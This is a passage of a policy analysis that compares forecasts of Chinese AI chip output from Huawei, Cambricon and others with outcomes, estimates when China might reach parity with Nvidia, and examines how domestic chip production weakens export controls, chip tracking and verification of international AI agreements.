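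The *Made in China 2025* plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Commentators usually applied the 70% target to semiconductors, though the plan's wording was broader. On that reading, China missed the target by a wide margin. IC Insights put the domestic share at 15.9% in 2020, and TechInsights put it at 23.3% in 2023, a third of the 70% target.

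IC Insights' forecast, by contrast, was too low. It expected the share to rise by 0.7 percentage points a year, slightly faster than in the 2010s, and China passed the level forecast for 2025 at least two years early. TechInsights' ten-year comparison implies a share of 14.9% in 2013. If the two firms counted in the same way, the share rose by only one percentage point between 2013 and 2020, then by more than seven in the next three years. The trend before the main controls was therefore a poor guide to the years after them, when Chinese chipmakers invested heavily and their customers had new reasons to buy from domestic suppliers.

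The definition of a Chinese chip made an even larger difference than the forecasting error. IC Insights counted every chip made in China, including those from factories owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Companies headquartered in China supplied only 5.9% of the market in 2020. A government that wants protection from foreign controls would care more about the lower number.

#### Huawei's output in 2025

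In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. McGuire cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who already expected 300,000 to 400,000. IDC later counted 812,000 cards, about four times Kessler's maximum.

Hidden foreign inputs probably explain much of that error. The 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected would need about 1.46 million logic dies, and Huawei had obtained 2.9 million from TSMC. It had also stockpiled enough foreign HBM for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Kessler spoke of production capacity, which could mean all the chips Huawei could finish or only those it could make without foreign dies or HBM. The forecast of 200,000 was far too low for finished chips, but it was probably too high for chips with only Chinese dies and HBM, because Chinese companies made hardly any HBM in 2025.

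Huawei can use its stockpile only once, and Epoch AI expects it to finish its foreign HBM during 2026. An analyst who quadruples every later forecast for Huawei to correct for this miss could therefore badly distort the one for 2027, even though the same correction would have improved a forecast for 2025.

Patel and colleagues were almost exactly right about 2025, mainly because they tracked the stockpiles. They also had the advantage of publishing in September, when two thirds of the year had passed. McGuire published in December, but his median was still half the outcome. His high case was accurate for 2025, although he described its assumptions as "very aggressive".

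McGuire also made a political forecast that has fared badly. He judged that China's refusal to import Nvidia's H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then approved the much faster H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. A wish to protect domestic suppliers explains this more simply, though Beijing may still have been bargaining for newer chips. McGuire reasoned from how badly Chinese companies needed computing power and gave too little weight to what their government wanted.

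#### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million includes 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The other 990,000 fall just short of a million, so the forecast may well hold as literally stated.

Patel and colleagues estimated the HBM shortage well, but the conclusion they drew from it looks wrong. They wrote that Nvidia and AMD would have "effectively 0 competition in China" once the foreign HBM ran out, because slower memory would not suit leading models. They did not foresee how Huawei would design around the shortage or how willing buyers would be to accept the result. Huawei responded with the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use slower memory, and buyers have bid up its price. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the price of a 950PR card rose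 from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September, and that of a 910C board from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

Their forecasts for CXMT were too low for ordinary DRAM and probably too optimistic for HBM. They expected CXMT to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, while Counterpoint Research puts its capacity at 320,000. They also thought CXMT could probably make HBM3E in 2026, but it made only small quantities, and Reuters' sources expected limited production around the end of the year.

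Morgan Stanley predicted that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips would rise from 34% in 2024 to 82% in 2027. A linear rise would have reached 50% in 2025, but IDC put the domestic share of cards that year at 41%. By that measure, China was somewhat behind the forecast. Measured by computing power, it might have been ahead, since Nvidia's cards in China included slow H20s. Beijing could also raise the share to the forecast level by refusing more imports, without any increase in domestic output.

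Cambricon's target depends more directly on factories. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, of which as many as 300,000 would be its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. IDC counted about 116,000 Cambricon cards in 2025, so shipments would have to more than quadruple. DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026 leaves at most 1.06 million high-end accelerators for all Chinese vendors other than Huawei. Cambricon would need almost half of them, and another of those vendors, Alibaba's T-Head, sold more than twice as many cards as Cambricon in 2025.

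Bloomberg also reported that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies worked. If those dies are as big as the 910C's and each chip needs one, a wafer would supply about 16 chips, and making 300,000 chips a year would take roughly 1,600 wafers a month, or 3,100 if each chip needs two dies. Even the higher figure is a small part of the lowest estimate of SMIC's capacity, so poor yields alone need not keep Cambricon from reaching its target. It would still have to compete with Huawei for those wafers and obtain the HBM. Its recent sales, which fell short of expectations as chips became scarce, suggest it is having trouble with at least one of these.

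A forecast that covers only Huawei and Cambricon would miss growth at smaller vendors. TrendForce reports that Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units this year, partly by diverting chips it had meant to use itself. That is nearly as many as Cambricon sold to all its customers in 2025.

### Huawei's changing roadmap

Companies' own product plans are another kind of forecast. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, set out Huawei's at its September 2025 conference, promising a new generation every year with twice the computing power of the last. A year later, Huawei brought the next generation forward:

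| Product | Plan in September 2025 | Plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT, for training and writing answers | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR, for reading prompts | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD, chips per system | 15,488 | 4,096 |

Huawei originally gave one date for the whole 960 series, so it has now split the line as well as speeding it up. Epoch AI's estimate of a 17.5-fold gap between individual chips in 2027 is based on the old dates, so the gap should now last for less of that year. The new schedule also brings forward the first Huawei chip to match the H200, which McGuire had not expected until the end of 2027.

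Huawei has apparently cut the number of chips in the Atlas 960, the system that links these chips, by almost three quarters. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) lists it with up to 4,096 chips and a rated speed of 8 million trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is about 2,000 trillion per chip, as Xu had promised, so the chip's specification seems unchanged. The smaller Atlas 960 would only match the rated speed of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 in the 2025 plan. According to Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026), the Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of its planned maximum.

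An expert quoted in SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026) attributes the smaller Atlas 960 to limited production capacity and HBM supply. The difficulty of keeping larger systems running may also have contributed. The reports conflict, since Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) still describes clusters of 15,488 chips, but Huawei could be planning a smaller version first.

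Some of the engineering has clearly advanced. Wallstreetcn reports that the Atlas 960 replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 of a new type that Huawei developed. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or over 130 watts per chip in a 4,096-chip system, and doubles the time between failures.

An earlier launch will not necessarily raise Huawei's total computing power. Xu's plan gives the 960 twice the computing speed and twice the memory of the 950, so computing power per gigabyte stays the same. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to sell a 950DT with 96 gigabytes in 2026. Compared with that chip, a 960DT with 250 to 288 gigabytes would provide a quarter to a third less computing power per gigabyte of scarce HBM, though Huawei could avoid this by selling a version with less memory. If the 960DT depends mostly on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, as The Information reported, we can infer little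 about Chinese suppliers from its early arrival.

Huawei can choose when to launch a chip, but it has less control over how many it ships. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company has admitted supply cannot keep up, and Shilov reports that it has postponed selling its AI chips abroad to serve customers at home. Xu had presented the 2025 roadmap as a foundation for computing "both in China and around the world".

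Huawei's deployment figures are also hard to turn into chip counts. In September 2025, Xu reported more than 300 linked systems, each with up to 384 chips, at over 20 customers. AsiaOne reports more than 1,000 systems and more than 370 customers a year later, but Huawei did not say how many chips those systems contain. The average fell from about 15 systems per customer to fewer than three, so Huawei has reached many more buyers with small orders. If the newer systems contain fewer chips, chip shipments grew more slowly than the number of systems.

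The specifications may be imprecise. Открытые системы says some industry experts think Huawei understates its chips' performance to stay below export-control limits. If they are right, estimates in H100e are too low. But Huawei has little reason to understate performance, because American limits do not stop it from selling faster chips that SMIC makes for it.

### When would output reach parity?

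Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone, and about 100 times as much in 2028. Suppose that the gap keeps halving every two years:

years to parity = 2 × log₂(200) ≈ 15.3

That puts parity in about 2041. Small changes in the inputs move this date by decades:

| Assumption | Gap in 2026 | Later gap | Years to halve | Parity |
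|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimates | 200× | 100× in 2028 | 2.0 | 2041 |
| Slower progress | 200× | 150× in 2028 | 4.8 | 2063 |
| Faster progress | 200× | 50× in 2028 | 1.0 | 2034 |
| Less Chinese HBM in 2026 only | 400× | 100× in 2028 | 1.0 | 2035 |
| Memory bandwidth, not computing power | 71× | 32× in 2028 | 1.7 | 2037 |
| Optimistic 2030 case | 200× | 22–33× in 2030 | 1.3–1.5 | 2036–2038 |

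The fourth row shows a weakness in the method. If CXMT makes half as much HBM as expected in 2026 but recovers by 2028, the calculation brings parity forward by six years, because a worse start makes the later improvement look faster. Recent reports of delays at CXMT make this a practical problem.

A more serious problem with the 2041 parity date is that it combines two opposing trends. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink by 2028 but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow. If both trends continued, Huawei would have as much HBM as Nvidia by about 2031, but Nvidia would still get about 40 times as much computing power from the same amount. To reach parity in 2041, Huawei would need more than 20,000 times as much HBM as Nvidia, which is not plausible. The date is useful as a measure of the gap's size, but in practice parity would require Huawei's chips to stop falling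 behind in computing power per gigabyte.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. If Nvidia's output quadruples between 2028 and 2030, as Epoch AI expects it to between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia would still make 22 to 33 times as much. If Nvidia stopped growing in 2028, it would make about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030. Nvidia's growth therefore matters nearly as much as China's, and shortages of memory, electricity or customers could slow Nvidia down. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in the number of chips Huawei makes by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

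Domestic vendors could win most of the Chinese market much sooner, because they only have to outsell the foreign chips that both governments allow in. They supplied 41% of cards in 2025. Huawei expects to ship nearly twice as many Ascend chips in 2026 as in 2025, and hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s remain undelivered in Hong Kong, so Chinese vendors may already have a majority of officially sold data-centre accelerators. If Nvidia delivers large numbers of its less powerful graphics cards, Chinese vendors might not reach a majority of all cards until 2027 or later.

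The executives whom Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed are the closest thing to an expert panel on this question. If the domestic share of their accelerator budgets kept rising at the pace they planned in July 2026, it would pass 50% in the second half of 2027.

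## What substitution means for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Governments already do this through export controls, and researchers have proposed enforcing international agreements on AI in the same way. Many of these proposals depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries making nearly all advanced accelerators. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main exception, and their share of the supply grows as China replaces more imported chips.

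### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating chips instead of algorithms or data. Training a leading model takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers. Regulators can also count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and treat the total as a rough guide to its abilities.

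The small number of suppliers also helps compute governance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

A Chinese supply chain mainly weakens the power to withhold chips. It does little to hide a large data centre, and Ascends may even be easier to detect than Nvidia chips if they use more electricity for the same work. Regulators can still convert Ascends into H100e as long as Huawei's specifications are accurate. The effects on particular tools differ:

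| Tool | What it relies on | Effect of a separate Chinese supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Export denial | China's need for foreign chips, memory and machines | Loses force gradually |
| Tracking and location checks | Sellers' records and a secret key in each chip | Misses domestic chips |
| Features built into chips | Designers who must obey US rules | Does not reach Ascend |
| Training-compute thresholds | Honest reporting by developers | Fewer outside companies can check the reports |
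| Treaty verification | A small number of factories to watch | Inspectors need access to Chinese foundries and memory plants |

### Export denial, tracking and built-in features

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would be effective because chips become outdated within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

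The proposal assumes that only member states make the latest chips. In September 2024 Belfield judged that domestic alternatives were "years if not decades away". That still looks reasonable for chips with no foreign parts, given how little HBM China makes. But Huawei can already make enough chips with some foreign parts to partly offset the loss of Nvidia's. Controls on HBM and lithography machines should stay effective longer than controls on finished chips.

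Access to chips also works less well as a reward if a government does not want its companies to depend on them. Beijing kept most H200s out in 2026, so offering similar chips would probably not persuade it to accept inspections. Offering EUV machines might, but that would speed up substitution.

**Tracking.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that could be in place within about a year, including site inspections, audits of cloud companies and short-notice requests to send back particular chips. Inspectors need to watch for fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

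One of the cheaper methods measures a chip's distance from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

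Location checks build on American export rules, which give officials licence records and a reason to demand access. An Ascend chip that Huawei sells inside China has no American exporter or export licence. Location checks could technically work on it, but Huawei would install the secret key that identifies the chip. If Huawei kept a copy, a computer elsewhere could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting this key as the main security problem for location checks in general. Chinese officials would have a similar reason to distrust keys installed by Nvidia.

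Other proposals would build controls into the chip. In one design, thousands of small circuits each need a regularly renewed digital licence, and the chip stops working without it. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Other designs would count a chip's operations or record what it was used to train.

Ansari rates 20 hardware tools and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least ready. Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If they started now, the controls would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would be making 12 to 18 million H100e a year by 2030, and an American requirement to include the controls would not apply to those chips.

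Such a requirement could also speed up substitution. Chinese regulators already had security concerns about the H20, and a chip that a foreign government could switch off would worry them much more.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws apply extra rules to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models, and developers of models above it must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is the same whether a developer trains on Nvidia or Ascend chips.

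Substitution could make it harder for a regulator to check what developers report. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, made cloud companies report large clusters of chips and foreign customers who trained large models. That approach works only if the cloud company answers to the regulator. A Chinese developer that trains on Ascend chips in a Chinese data centre may not need an American chip seller or cloud provider at all. But Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, so the problem is not unique to China.

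### Verification inside Chinese factories

Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread a training run over several sites. Many of the technical tools for verification are years away, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often take their place. Export controls make verification easier by limiting how many governments have large numbers of chips. China would have to take part anyway because of its data centres, but its domestic chip production means that inspectors would also need to enter its factories.

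Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go furthest in saying how this would work. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, would work like this:

- The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions.
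- Members would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22.
- They would declare every group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power, or more memory than 16 H100s, within 120 days.
- Inspectors would follow new chips from the making of logic dies and HBM to installation in a declared data centre.
- Production would stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

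The draft explicitly covers Chinese chips, listing Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among the systems that members must declare. At about 0.8 H100e per chip, that system has roughly 19 times the permitted computing power. The memory limit, 1,280 gigabytes (the memory of 16 H100s), applies to smaller groups of Ascends. Fourteen Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each would exceed it, while it would take 33 to exceed the computing limit.

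Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain" but consider it quite feasible to monitor chip production. Inspectors would have to watch SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and XMC, several packaging companies and any factories that Huawei runs. They could then compare the number of parts supplied with the number of chips produced. For example, if SMIC made two million working dies for the Ascend 950 and Huawei declared only 900,000 chips, at two dies per chip, inspectors would ask what had happened to the other 200,000 dies.

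Poor yields make such accounts easier to falsify. If 35% of dies worked but the foundry reported 30%, it could hide one in seven of its working dies. The draft partly deals with this by treating defective AI chips as working until inspectors have watched them being destroyed. Inspectors would need to apply the same rule to individual dies.

Scher and colleagues suggest recognising AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM, which could leave another gap. This test would probably miss the Ascend 950PR, half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, so inspectors would also have to track the logic dies.

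Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity and Huawei's output are too rough to replace access to the factories. A hidden batch of 100,000 Ascend chips, only 7% of Huawei's expected 2026 output, would not show up in those estimates.

Intrusive monitoring has precedents. A 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile factories for 13 years, though they stayed outside the buildings and checked departing vehicles. Inspectors at a chip factory would learn much more, including its yields and which foreign machines it used. As long as the United States is trying to limit SMIC's production, Chinese officials will suspect that the United States would use this information to tighten its controls.

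The draft would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to manufacture them. SMIC would have to stop improving its AI chip processes while they were about half as dense as TSMC's, and it would still need American consent to receive an EUV machine. China might think this would make its disadvantage permanent, but the same rules would stop Nvidia from pulling further ahead.

**Checking how chips are used.** Cameras, power meters and network limits can work on any make of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest in *How to Catch a GPU* that such external checks might cover chips without built-in security. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. Training sends far more data between chips than answering users does, so a group of perhaps 128 chips with slow connections to other groups could run existing models but not join a large training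 run.

This limit would affect Huawei more than Nvidia, because an NVL72 would fit within it but a CloudMatrix 384 would not. A fair limit might therefore have to be based on total computing power instead of the number of chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and conclude that finding hidden chips would be the hardest task for inspectors. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100e. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100e looks like that of a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a country actively hides its chips.

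Koopmanschap and Barten put an upper limit on the size of a hidden site by counting chips whose owners are unknown. They estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips in 2026 would more than double that number if none of those chips were monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that new chips can be tracked because TSMC, ASML and three foreign memory makers dominate production, but they do not analyse how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

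### How much training Huawei's output could support

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, but training thresholds are absolute amounts. The total for a training run is:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100e. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, about what Huawei reported for its Pangu Ultra MoE model, 90 days of training would give:

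880,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^27 operations

A tenth of the year's chip output would provide 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is 20 times the EU threshold and about ten times what Belfield reports for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Reaching the threshold would take about 4,300 H100e, or 0.5% of that output.

| Chips | Computing power (H100e) | Operations in 90 days |
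|---|---|---|
| All Ascends made in 2026 | 880,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| A tenth of them | 88,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, as DeepSeek plans | 80,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 12,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| About 6,000 Ascends at the speed of the Pangu run | – | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Largest undeclared group under the draft agreement | 16 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

Nobody could use the whole year's output for one training run, because Huawei delivers the chips throughout the year to hundreds of customers, most of whom need them to serve users. Excluding the 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, a tenth of the output would still give about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

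A tenth of the output in one place is more realistic, since DeepSeek wants about that much for its data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek plans to use the chips for inference, but a training run on this scale would need about 150,000 chips, 25 times as many as the Pangu run, and would be much harder than any that Huawei has documented. If each chip failed once every five years, the run would have a chip failure about every 18 minutes. At the 11.7% utilisation that engineers got from DeepSeek-V4-Pro before tuning, it would still reach about 8 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold.

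China could therefore train models that regulators consider risky long before it matched Nvidia's output, but it would still be at a disadvantage in the largest runs. Belfield cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations will be possible by 2030. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, all the Ascend chips made that year would complete only a seventh to a fifth of such a run in 90 days.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 88,000 H100e today would need about 9,800 in two years, just below the cluster size that satellites can reliably detect. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

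### What to do with the American lead

People who agree that the United States is well ahead in chips disagree about how it should use that lead.

**Tighter controls.** Chhabra (2025), of the American AI company Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic also uses two scenarios for 2028 to argue that democracies should lead in AI and that export controls protect their advantage in computing power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls as well as a security argument for them.

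The supply evidence suggests that controls on HBM and chipmaking tools would be most effective, since Huawei still depends heavily on foreign memory and China makes few advanced lithography machines. But new restrictions cannot remove the machines SMIC already has, and they give Chinese toolmakers more customers.

Some people see the lead as a chance to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). The same September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The two requests fit together because American developers risk less by slowing down if Chinese developers lack the chips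 to overtake them. Beijing's hostile response shows how hard it would be to present such a plan as a basis for cooperation.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. It opens by arguing that many developers can build powerful AI, so the risks depend heavily on how carefully they do it. This argument does not depend on China's shortage of chips.

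**Negotiating from strength.** Belfield would offer countries access to chips in return for following safety rules, which would give China a way out of the export controls. The offer is worth most while Chinese chips are scarce and slow. Ansari likewise warns that developing and deploying controls built into chips could take about as long as chip production will stay concentrated. After their reversals over the H20, American officials would also have to convince China that they would honor the deal.

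Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States may not need an agreement in the short term. If strong export controls and good security around its models preserved its lead, it could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about the United States acting alone, estimating in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

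Nvidia's Jensen Huang favours **selling chips** to China. The governance argument for this policy is that developers who depend on Nvidia are easier to influence than those who have switched to Ascend. American officials could require location checks on the chips they approve and threaten to stop future sales. Beijing wants to avoid such dependence, which makes this strategy difficult. The chips would also add to China's training capacity. At the same utilisation, the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days.

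Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement they propose, so they also describe a gradual route. The United States and China could begin now with emergency hotlines, joint research on verification and a confidential exchange of data-centre locations, then test inspections before agreeing to any limits. The early steps would not require either country to change its chip policy.

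Belfield doubts that China would join an international AI agency soon, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. It could supervise the companies that make most of the world's AI chips, but it would have no right to inspect SMIC or CXMT.
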